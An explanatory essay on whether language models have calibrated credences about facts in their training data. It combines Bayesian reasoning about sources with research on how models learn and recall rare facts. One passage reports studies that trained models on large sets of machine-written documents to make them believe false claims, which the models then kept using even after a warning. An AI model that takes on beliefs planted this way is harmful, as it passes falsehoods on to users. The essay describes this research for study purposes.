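# Do language models have calibrated credences about facts in their training data?

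## Language models, credences and the question

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, its training corpus. Many documents in that corpus state or imply that Paris is the capital of France. Other facts appear only once, such as the birthday of a woman whose only mention is in a local newspaper's obituary. A reader who remembered the whole corpus could name both the capital and the birthday with almost no doubt. However, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, observe that models rarely err on country capitals, and expect errors on facts that lack repeated support in the data, such as birthdays that only an obituary records.

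A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. A set of credences is calibrated when, for example, 70% of the claims held at 0.7 are true. It is an open question whether a language model has credences about the capital or the birthday at all. If it does, they may be calibrated and still fall far short of what the training data would justify.

### How a base model learns from text

Before training, software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which becomes the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) explain that a language model is a function on tokens. It takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These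 probabilities add up to 1 and estimate how likely each token is to come next. After "Paris is the capital of", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "France".

A program can use the same function to generate text. It picks a token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If a model gives "12" a probability of 0.1 as the next token, and gives "March" a probability of 0.5 after "12", the answer "12 March" has a probability of 0.05.

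Training sets the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix how it computes its probabilities. Keeling and Street put their number in the hundreds of billions. At each position in the corpus the training program compares the model's output with the token that actually comes next and computes a penalty, the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

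If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. The loss rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 3.51 at 0.03. An algorithm then calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss, moves each one slightly in that direction, and repeats the process on more text.

Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies with which tokens follow one another in text. Suppose that an opening occurs many times in the corpus and that "Paris" follows it in a share q of the cases. If the model always gives "Paris" probability p and everything else 1 − p, its average loss on that choice is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero shows that the loss is smallest when p = q. The model's probabilities therefore reflect the truth only as far as the text is truthful. For the capital of France, frequency and truth mostly coincide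 because writers rarely get the capital wrong.

The sentence in the obituary occurs only once, so there is hardly a frequency for the model to match. If training passes over the corpus a single time, the sentence contributes one small adjustment to parameters that every other document also adjusts. Training corpora often run to trillions of words (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026), and many of the other documents contain other people's birthdays on other dates. How much of that one adjustment survives the rest of training is an empirical question, and the loss formula doesn't guarantee that enough survives for the model to reproduce the date.

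### Base models and post-training

A base model is a language model trained only on next-token prediction. Millière and Buckner call it a completion engine, good at continuing a text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions. It may respond to a question with an answer or with another question, as if continuing a quiz sheet.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it further on selected pairs of prompts and responses, which teach it the form of a conversation. They then use people's rankings of its responses to make it favour answers that are, for instance, helpful and honest. The assistant still assigns a probability to every possible next token, but that probability now reflects the raters' preferences as well as an estimate of how a text will continue. A probability of 0.8 therefore need not mean the same thing as it did before post-training.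 *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports experiments in which base models that answered briefly were reliably calibrated, but post-trained models often were not.

Millière and Buckner regard it as a fallacy to infer that a model can only have opinions about tokens because it learned by predicting them. The objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does, and post-training optimises the model for things other than prediction. A description of a model's training cannot settle whether the trained model has anything like confidence in a fact.

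### Credence and all-or-nothing belief

In everyday talk, people mostly treat belief as all or nothing: a person believes a claim, disbelieves it or suspends judgement. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, shows what this leaves out with the example of a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She stakes her life on the brakes every day but would not stake it on fusion. When she reads about new difficulties in reactor design, she still believes that fusion is viable, but less firmly. We can describe both the difference between her two beliefs and the change after her reading with credences, or degrees of belief, but not with the three all-or-nothing categories.

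Credences also remove a puzzle about consistency. In the lottery paradox, which Titelbaum takes from Henry Kyburg, a fair lottery has sold a million tickets. A ticket holder believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that some ticket will win. Each belief seems reasonable, but together they contradict one another. A credence of 0.999999 that any given ticket will lose, however, is consistent with a credence of 1 that one of them will win.

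The obscure birthday is like a lottery with 365 tickets, ignoring leap years. Someone who has never heard of the woman should have a credence of about 0.997, for each date, that it is not her birthday, while being certain that one of them is. A second person read the obituary years ago and remembers only that the birthday was in March. If she spreads her confidence evenly over that month, her credence in 12 March is 1/31, or about 3%. Neither person believes that the birthday is 12 March or could answer with any assurance, but the second person's credence in that date, which is correct, is about twelve times as high. A language model could similarly retain some information from the obituary, but too little to give a firm answer.

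### What an ideal Bayesian agent would do with the obituary

Judging whether 3% is too low requires a standard, and philosophers usually take one from Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how credences ought to fit together and change. An ideal Bayesian agent has credences that obey the axioms of probability, forgets nothing, sees every logical consequence of what it accepts, and updates by conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the axioms for a finite set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true: no credence is negative, the credences in the possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in a claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where the claim is true.

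Conditionalization is the rule that the new credence in a claim equals the old credence in it given the evidence just learned. The reason for the rule, according to *Conditionalization*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, is that learning should reflect one's past suppositions. Before opening the newspaper, an agent might think that the birthday is very probably 12 March, supposing that the obituary says so. After reading that date in the obituary, the agent should think that the birthday is very probably 12 March. To apply the rule, the agent sets the credence of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero and multiplies the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1.

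To apply the rule, suppose the agent knows only that the woman had a birthday and gives each date a credence of 1/365. It also assumes that obituaries print the right date 99% of the time and that misprints are spread evenly over the other dates. It then reads "12 March" in her obituary.

| Possibility | Credence before | After zeroing | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday is 12 March, obituary prints 12 March | 0.00271 | 0.00271 | 0.99 |
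| Birthday is another date, obituary prints 12 March | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.01 |
| Obituary prints another date | 0.99726 | 0 | 0 |

One document raises the agent's credence in 12 March from about 0.3% to 99%. The result depends on the starting credences, and Bayesians disagree about which are reasonable. Some accept any that obey the axioms. Others require an agent to treat possibilities alike unless it has a reason not to, which is why the credences here start evenly spread over 365 dates. The dispute makes little difference in this case, since an agent that started with a tenth of that credence in 12 March would still end at about 91%.

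Repetition adds little to such an agent's credence. If a second, independent document gave the same date with the same reliability, the credence would rise from 99% to above 99.9999%. After one mention, the agent is already almost as sure of the birthday as of the capital of France.

### The puzzle

The obituary was in the training corpus, so an agent that had conditionalized on the corpus would be nearly sure that the date was 12 March. But the model may give that date a probability of only a few per cent. That is a very large gap for a claim that the corpus settles, meaning roughly that a reader with perfect recall and sensible judgement of sources could be nearly certain whether it is true.

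The figure of a few per cent is an illustration that no one has measured, and the evidence around it is indirect. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn. A model that spread its probability thinly over many dates would be expected to give such scattered answers. But the test does not show whether the correct date was in the model's training data.

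A mathematical result from the same line of work is closer to the obituary case but doesn't settle it. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on how often a calibrated model must state falsehoods about arbitrary facts, those that follow from no pattern in the data. In a later version by Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should err on at least about 20% of birthday facts. But the proof uses the share of facts that appear once to estimate how many facts are missing from the data, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It therefore shows that a model will err about people whose birthdays are missing from its training data. Only experiments can show whether it will also err on a birthday that appears there once.

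### Three questions in one

Calling a model's 3% a credence assumes that the model has credences. Keeling and Street point out that philosophers normally understand credences as mental states that, together with desires, explain what someone does. They think that researchers who attribute credences to models mean this literally, and that models plausibly have such states, though the evidence is inconclusive. A token's probability also differs from confidence in a claim. The words "She was born on" can be followed by "a Tuesday" or "a farm" as easily as by a date, so a model may give "12" a low probability there without being uncertain about the birthday. In a text about common mistakes, it may give a false answer a high probability.

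How to measure a credence, if there is one, is a separate problem. Keeling and Street group the usual techniques by what the researcher examines. A researcher can ask the model how sure it is. Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, so that if the model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, the inferred confidence is 95%. A third is to ask whether a claim is true or false and read off the probability of the token "True". For the obscure birthday, a model might conceivably claim to be 90% sure, give 12 March in 4 of 100 samples, and assign a probability of 0.6 to "True". The researcher can't work out from the definition of a credence which number to use. Keeling and Street worry that all of these techniques could miss a model's credences even if it has them. An engineer who only wants usable warnings can accept this, since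 a probability may be well calibrated whether or not it reflects a mental state.

Whether a model's credences are good enough depends on whether the standard is calibration or the Bayesian ideal. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 birthdays, each stated once, in an obituary. A model that gives its favoured date 3% every time and is right about 30 times is calibrated on those answers. So is the agent in the table, which gives the printed date 99% and is right about 990 times. Calibration doesn't distinguish the two because it compares confidence with accuracy and ignores how much of the available evidence the confidence draws on. Compared with a reader who remembers the corpus, the model has lost most of the information in the obituaries. One can reply that perfect memory is an unfair demand on any finite system, and that a model which has lost the date does better to spread its probability than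 to be sure of a wrong one. On that view, the complaint is about the model's memory rather than its credences.

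## When training data settle a claim

Anyone who complains that a model has lost what the obituaries contained is assuming that the obituaries settled the birthdays. Whether they did depends on more than a document in the corpus giving a date.

### Stated, true and next in the text

Three claims about the woman's birthday are easy to confuse: that some document in the corpus gives it as 12 March, that she was born on 12 March, and that the words "12 March" come next in a particular text. An obituary may misprint the date, and the true date may not appear in any document. Even if nobody doubts the woman's birthday, a short story about a namesake may continue with a day in June.

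In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) translate philosophers' definitions of knowledge into conditions for language models. On their definition, a model believes a claim if it assigns the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives, such as Berlin against Hamburg for the capital of Germany. They do not equate belief with the probability of a sentence, because most models could give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. They note that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but a longer paraphrase with Hamburg, so even the comparison between alternatives can depend on the wording.

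### The perfect-recall reader

A claim is settled if a reader with perfect recall of the corpus would be nearly certain about it. She has no other evidence and cannot visit the registry office. She must also judge a newspaper's reliability from the corpus, for instance by comparing its other dates with those in parish registers and encyclopaedias.

Such a reader can be nearly certain and wrong. If a clerk mistyped the birthday in the register and every later document copied it, she would be very confident in a false date. She would be uncertain about many other claims, because the corpus doesn't mention them, because two women share a name, or because documents conflict and nothing shows which is more reliable.

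### One source, two sources and copies

The obituary calculation also applies to a less reliable source. Suppose a newspaper prints the right date 90% of the time and otherwise prints a wrong date picked at random. If all 365 dates are equally likely beforehand and the newspaper prints 12 March, the reader's credence in that date should be 0.9.

Now a second newspaper, equally reliable and working independently, also prints 12 March. For the date to be wrong, both newspapers must have erred and the second must have hit on the same wrong date as the first, a chance of 1 in 364. Their agreement is therefore strong evidence:

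credence in 12 March = 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²/364) ≈ 0.99997

The second figure assumes that the newspapers worked independently. If one copied the date from the other, it would have printed 12 March whether or not that was correct, so it adds no evidence and the credence stays at 0.9. The reader usually can't be sure whether one copied. If c is the probability that the second newspaper copied the first, each 0.9² in the formula becomes 0.9 × (c + 0.9(1 − c)), and 0.1²/364 becomes 0.1 × (c + 0.1(1 − c)/364).

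| Probability that the second newspaper copied | Credence in 12 March |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99997 |
| 0.01 | 0.9987 |
| 0.1 | 0.988 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 |
| 1 | 0.9 |

Even a 1% chance of copying multiplies the remaining doubt by about 37. A thousand web pages that give the same date may therefore be little better evidence than one page, if most of them copied it from the same source.

The same arithmetic applies when sources disagree. If one independent newspaper prints 12 March and another prints 5 June, the reader should give each date a probability of about 47% and leave about 5% for the rest of the year. If a third independent newspaper prints 12 March, the probability of that date rises to about 99.97%. A model that had learned only how often each date follows the woman's name would give 12 March a probability of two thirds.

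### Hard cases

Whether the training data settle a singleton, a fact that appears in them exactly once, depends on how reliable its source is. An obituary page that is right 99% of the time comes close to settling a birthday on its own. A birthday from a newspaper that is right 90% of the time has a one in ten chance of being wrong, which few people would call near certainty. Even when the data settle a date, a model may not be able to recall it if it appears only once.

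Several documents can together imply a fact that none of them states. Suppose one article reports that a woman was born on the day a town's bridge opened, and another reports that the bridge opened on 12 March. A reader who remembers both can work out her birthday. But if each article independently has a 90% chance of being right, the reader should be only about 81% confident in that birthday. An ideal Bayesian agent knows everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so for such an agent a textbook that lists the axioms would settle every theorem. It makes more sense to count only steps that a competent reader could actually take, so a corpus does not settle a theorem that nobody has yet been able to prove.

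Counting documents works worst for popular misconceptions. More pages may assert that blood type shapes personality than deny it. But if the assertions repeat one another and the denials rest on separate studies, a sensible reader would conclude from the corpus that the claim is false. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer falsely. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) recount in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models repeated human falsehoods on it and that larger models were generally less truthful, as one might expect if they imitated their corpus more closely. Later work found that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size. These results come from models that are now several generations old.

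A corpus gathered over twenty years will name several prime ministers of the same country, and most of its documents may name one who has since left office. The claim "She is prime minister" therefore needs a date before it can be checked. Given a date, a reader who knows when each document appeared can usually tell whether the claim is true. If a model is asked who is prime minister and spreads its probability over three names, the missing date may be the reason, and the model may have no doubt about who held office when.

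DynamicQA, a dataset of real questions, separates facts that never change, facts that change over time, and facts that depend on viewpoint. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote lecture, reports that prompts with an altered answer easily changed models' answers about facts that never change, but had less effect on their answers about facts that change regularly. This is surprising because one would expect a reader who knew which facts go out of date to accept new answers about those facts more easily.

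For fiction, what the training data settle depends on whether a claim is about the story or the real world. They settle that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, and also that he never existed. Developers still have reasons to keep novels in the data. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares versions of BERT, an early language model, trained with and without fiction. Including fiction improved the prediction of words such as "you" and "could", even in Wikipedia articles, though proper names were among the words that the version trained with fiction predicted worst.

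Models can distinguish well-known fiction from fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers asked a model whether a named thing is real or fictional and compared the probabilities of those two words. The share of their combined probability on "real" averaged 0.994 for real things and 0.002 for familiar fictional ones. The researchers then trained 25 copies of the model, each on confident documents about one thing that does not exist. After this training, the average for familiar fiction rose only to 0.063. But the average reached 0.343 for a set of invented things that no body of commentary treats as fiction, and the gap between them and matching real things shrank from 0.938 to 0.620.

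### Which version a model adopts

The reader in the birthday calculation knows how reliable her sources are. To test whether models learn anything comparable, researchers train them on documents that deliberately conflict. Most of these documents describe invented people or events, so the models can't have learned the answer in earlier training. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of web-like documents about fictional events, built to study how models memorise facts.

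*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which the track record of a source, marked by a tag, changed how much a model learned from new documents. The researchers further trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about famous people, most of whom appeared only under random aliases. Separate documents each linked an alias to a name, such as Cleopatra, and began with one of two meaningless tags. Links with one tag always matched the questions and answers, and links with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new links alone, without questions and answers about those aliases. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their links had carried the reliable tag.

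The effect was small and falls well short of weighing evidence. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on links with a tag it had never seen than on links with the reliable tag. In a variant where the tags were right about reliability for 95% of the people, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a link fitted the questions and answers about that person. In the main set-up, a probe (a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activity) also failed to recover which tag had introduced an alias. A model that keeps no trace of where a statement came from cannot go back and discount a newspaper's obituaries after learning that the paper invented them, as a reader with perfect recall could.

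Real documents carry no reliability tags, but they do have a style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, wrote conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, five in the style of a newspaper and five in the style of a novel for each person, and trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on them. The model gave the newspaper version the higher probability in 63.9% of test statements, and in 80.1% of those about birth dates. It also preferred well-spelled biographies to badly spelled ones in 59.5% of statements. The researchers then added biographies of other people, in which texts in a neutral style agreed with either the newspaper version or the novel version. The preference for newspapers disappeared when this support was even, and reversed when nine in ten of the supporting texts agreed with the novels. The model had apparently learned which style tends to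 agree with the rest of the data. The score measures only which version got the higher probability, so a model that split its probability 51 to 49 would score the same as one that split it 99 to 1.

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on 1,000 invented people, each with two biographies that disagreed about a university or an employer, and on 1,000 people without any conflict. They decoded the predictions of GPT-2 XL, an older model, layer by layer. The probability narrowed towards a single answer through most of the network, then spread over competing answers in the last eight layers. In a second GPT-2 XL trained without the conflicting biographies, it kept narrowing to the end. The three other models showed the same pattern. The perfect-recall reader should also spread probability over both answers when two equally credible biographies disagree.

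A model may have learned more of the truth about common misconceptions than its answers suggest. Joshi and colleagues propose that sources which are right about one subject tend to be right about others and to share features such as a formal style. A model can therefore learn to imitate a truthful kind of author, which they call a persona. They trained Alpaca, a small assistant model, on correct answers to four fifths of the TruthfulQA questions. On the remaining fifth, its rate of truthful answers rose from 32% to 58% when they graded the answers themselves, and from 39% to 74% when an automated grader did. Training on false answers instead lowered the automated grader's figure to 10%. The two sets of questions had no facts in common, so the training is very unlikely to have supplied the new answers. However, part of the gain may come from a habit of answering "no", which is often correct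 because many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed style and frequency as cues to the correct answer by training models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Counting only the probability on the correct solution and on the errors that could have occurred, a model that copied these frequencies would put half on the correct solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59.0% on the correct solution, and models with 418 million to 3.1 billion parameters put 54.5% to 56.8% on it. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share stayed close to 50% at every size. Frequency then determined which solution was preferred. When the false rule supplied four of every five solutions,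 a model ranked the false solution higher in 90% of comparisons. In one corpus built differently, the correct solution did have a slight advantage over a single false rule, and Krestnikov leaves open why.

These were small models trained on artificial mathematics, but the corpora are simple enough to work out what the perfect-recall reader would conclude. If a corpus contains two consistent systems of answers, equally frequent and with no other evidence, she could not tell which was correct either. That corpus does not settle the problems, so an even split is not a failing. If the errors are random, she could notice that only one set of solutions follows a rule and become nearly certain that it is correct. The models' 59% or less is only a slight preference, even though the evidence is strong.

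Whether a model built for practical use accepts a new falsehood depends partly on what it has already learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger assistant model, each on 40,000 machine-written articles, textbooks and other documents supporting a single false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The models generally accepted plausible falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. They used these claims in later tasks and mostly kept to them even after a warning that their latest training had been false. They held claims that contradict basic science less firmly. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it.

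A reader with perfect recall would want to know where the 40,000 documents came from. If a single program wrote them all to support one claim, they are copies, as in the birthday calculation, and together they provide little more evidence than one document.

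## How facts in the data become facts the model can recall

A language model may need hundreds of copies of a document to learn a fact in it, because each exposure changes the model's parameters only slightly, whereas the perfect-recall reader learns almost nothing from a second copy. A model can therefore get a claim wrong even when its training data settles it. Training may have stored too little of the fact in the parameters, or the model may have stored the fact but fail to recall it when asked a particular question.

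### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy on thousands of factual questions with the number of training documents relevant to each question. To count these documents, they ran software that recognises names in text over 2.1 terabytes of training data. For a question about where Dante was born, the software counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

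The counts are rough. The researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions, and only 33% contained enough to answer the question. Ten relevant documents may therefore include only three or four that state the fact. Three independent documents would still be more than enough for the perfect-recall reader.

Questions about rare facts might also be harder for some other reason. To check, Kandpal and his co-authors trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions, which made up about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the original corpus, which suggests that those documents had caused the first model's accuracy. Both models did badly on questions with few relevant documents. The first model had apparently learned little from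 the few it saw, and a model would presumably learn little from a single obituary.

A more recent experiment with open training data removed names instead of documents. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of models with up to 3 billion parameters, one on ordinary text and one on the same text with placeholders such as "PERSON184" for most names. The models trained on placeholders scored close to chance when they had to answer factual questions from memory, partly because the researchers also replaced the names in the questions, so the models couldn't tell who or what the questions were about. But when the answer was in a text supplied with the question, these models did as well as the ordinary ones or better, so a model can evidently learn to read without learning facts about the people and things named in its training data.

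### Gaining and losing a fact

The document counts show that repetition matters, but they don't measure the effect of a single exposure. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured this directly in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They started with partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. They then continued the training with invented passages mixed in, such as one about the fortieth government of Mars. After every training step, they checked the probability the model gave to key phrases from these passages.

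The probability rose sharply after each exposure and then fell as training moved on to other text. To track the loss, the researchers calculated the share of the gain that remained, on a logarithmic scale:

retained share = (ln p later − ln p before) / (ln p at peak − ln p before)

Suppose the obituary raises the probability of "12 March" from 0.3% to 3%, and later training lowers it to 1%. The retained share of the gain in log probability is ln(1/0.3) / ln(3/0.3), or about 52%, but the model would still almost never give the right date.

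Some passages appeared once, some ten times in the same words, and some ten times in different words. Identical copies raised the probability more than paraphrases did, but the model also forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the two groups were at a similar level. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter version. A model that had already seen 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from each exposure than one that had seen 170 billion.

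Chang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for models' poor performance on rare facts. Each mention of a common fact builds on what the model retains from the last one. The model forgets much of what it gains from a rare fact before the next mention, and a fact that appears only once has no later mention to reinforce it.

Even frequent repetition may have no visible effect at first. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people and found that they learned in three phases. The models first learned how birth dates, universities and employers were distributed across the population. Their performance then stayed flat for a long time. Finally, they began to learn which details belonged to which person. The length of the flat phase was almost proportional to the number of people in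 the data.

A model in the flat phase predicts as well as an ideal model that has no information about individuals. If birthdays were spread evenly over the year, it would assign each date a probability of about 1/365 for every person. These probabilities would be calibrated, even though the model had already been trained on every person's birthday.

Zucchet and colleagues link the flat phase to the growth of the connections that carry information from a person's name to the point where the model must predict a detail. When they gave a new model a fully trained model's attention patterns (the weights that determine which earlier words a model uses), the flat phase disappeared. It was also shorter when a few people appeared much more often than the rest, though the model then learned facts about the rarer people more slowly. How much a model learns from an obituary may therefore depend on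 how much text about other people it has already been trained on.

### How much a model can hold

A model might also lose the birthday for lack of capacity. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated this capacity by training models on invented biographies and measuring how much information they stored. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options, so picking one date out of 365 takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100.

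At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. It would be enough for about 1.6 billion birthdays, if the model stored nothing else and the names took up no space. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, but also a calculation that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

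Models store much less useful knowledge when most of their training text is junk. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every useful one, a model that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful document reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, even though the model was given no explanation of the marker. The date in an obituary that appears once in the training data gets far less exposure than any fact in these experiments. If a model can't recall that date, it is more likely because training never stored it than because the parameters were full.

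### Stored but out of reach

A model can reproduce a document word for word and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as each person's birth date, university and employer. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half, who had appeared in the training data only through their biographies.

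The researchers varied how many versions of each biography the models read, and whether the sentences always came in the same order.

| Biographies of each person in the training data | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One wording, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One wording, one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, random order | 96.6% |

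With a single biography per person, the models could predict the first token of each detail more than 99% of the time, so they had stored the text. Larger models and more than 1,000 passes through the data did not solve the recall problem. The models recalled facts best when they were trained on the same facts in several wordings and orders.

Probes show why. After training on single biographies, a probe applied just after a person's name could identify the employer only about 2% of the time. It succeeded every time when applied just before the employer's name. The model had learned to predict the employer from all the sentences before it, so the person's name alone was not enough. After training on varied biographies, the probe could identify nearly every detail just after the person's name. Birth dates, which always came immediately after the name, were a partial exception in the single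 biographies, and the models answered 33% of questions about them correctly.

Two results suggest that other documents can make a fact easier to retrieve. When the researchers mixed questions about half the people into the original training, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even though each person had only one biography. Varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one. A real corpus contains many questions with answers and accounts of famous lives, so the obituary's date may be easier to retrieve than the table suggests, if the model stored it.

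### Storage and recall in recent models

The biographies are artificial and the models are small. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues looked for the same gap in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the preceding passage from the article. They counted it as known only if the model also usually answered four questions about it, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first show and which band played its first show there.

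The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts when they answered without writing out their reasoning first. With reasoning, they failed to recall 11% or 12%. Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a model had two ways to show that it had stored a fact but had to pass all four tests to count as knowing it.

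The comparison between rare and popular facts is less open to this objection. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models that good accuracy on rare facts might take a quadrillion parameters. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, though even an unpopular Wikipedia article is probably better represented in training data than an obituary in a local paper, since other websites often copy from Wikipedia.

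Rewording a question had no significant effect on average in these tests, though individual answers can change with the wording. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and generally got the best-calibrated confidence by averaging over five phrasings of the same statement.

One experiment suggests that recall often fails at the start of an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (October 2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. It corrected about two thirds of errors when the model had ranked the correct first token second to fifth, and under a third when the model had ranked it below the top thousand.

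The correct first token could help a model guess an answer it hasn't stored, just as someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may guess Paris if told that it begins with P. The researchers therefore gave four models a wrong first token as well, matched to the correct one by type of answer and by the probability the model had given it. The models continued more confidently from the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is evidence that they had stored something about the answer, but many of the corrections may still have been good guesses.

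### Reversed, combined and unstated facts

More repetition does not always help, because a question may require a different association from the one the documents repeat. From "Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk", the perfect-recall reader could say both where Oasis first played and which band played its first show at the Boardwalk. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on "A is B" often could not answer a question that gave B and asked for A, which they called the reversal curse.

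The reversal curse is milder in recent models but persists. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed that order. Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. When the models chose the answer from a list, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models had learned some connection in both directions. The tests used facts from Wikipedia, which other pages may state in the opposite order. They may therefore understate the problem for rare facts, since a fact that appears only once in the training data appears in only one order.

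Two-step questions, such as the one about the birthday of the woman born on the day the bridge opened, require a model to combine facts. Chang and colleagues found that training on a passage raised the probability of its individual sentences more than the probability of conclusions that combined several of them. Combining facts is harder still when they appear in separate documents. In 2024 Mikita Balesni, Tomasz Korbak and Owain Evans trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts in separate documents. The models could combine two of these facts if they wrote out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately.

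Models can sometimes infer a fact that no document states. In a 2024 experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, a model learned only the distances between a city with a code name and various known cities. It could then identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning. The researchers found this ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

Calderon and colleagues' results give indirect evidence about newer models. Reasoning before answering let models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and supply at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored. The models may have inferred some of that 20% from other facts, and some may be stored facts that the test for storage missed.

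### Thin data and failed recall

Suppose a user asks for the woman's birthday and the model gives 12 March a probability of 3%. The obituary may have appeared only once in the training data, and later training may have removed most of what the model learned from it. In that case, 3% may fairly reflect the information the model still has, and asking differently should not help much. Alternatively, the model may have stored the date but be unable to retrieve it when asked this question. It might then give 12 March a probability of 90% when completing the obituary's own sentence, or arrive at that date after some reasoning.

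Tests that supply part of a fact can overstate what a model knows. A model that remembers only that a birthday was in March will complete "12" with "March", and so appear to have known the full date. Models can also be confident about things on which they have little data. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, the models became overconfident about people they had never seen as soon as they began to learn about individuals.

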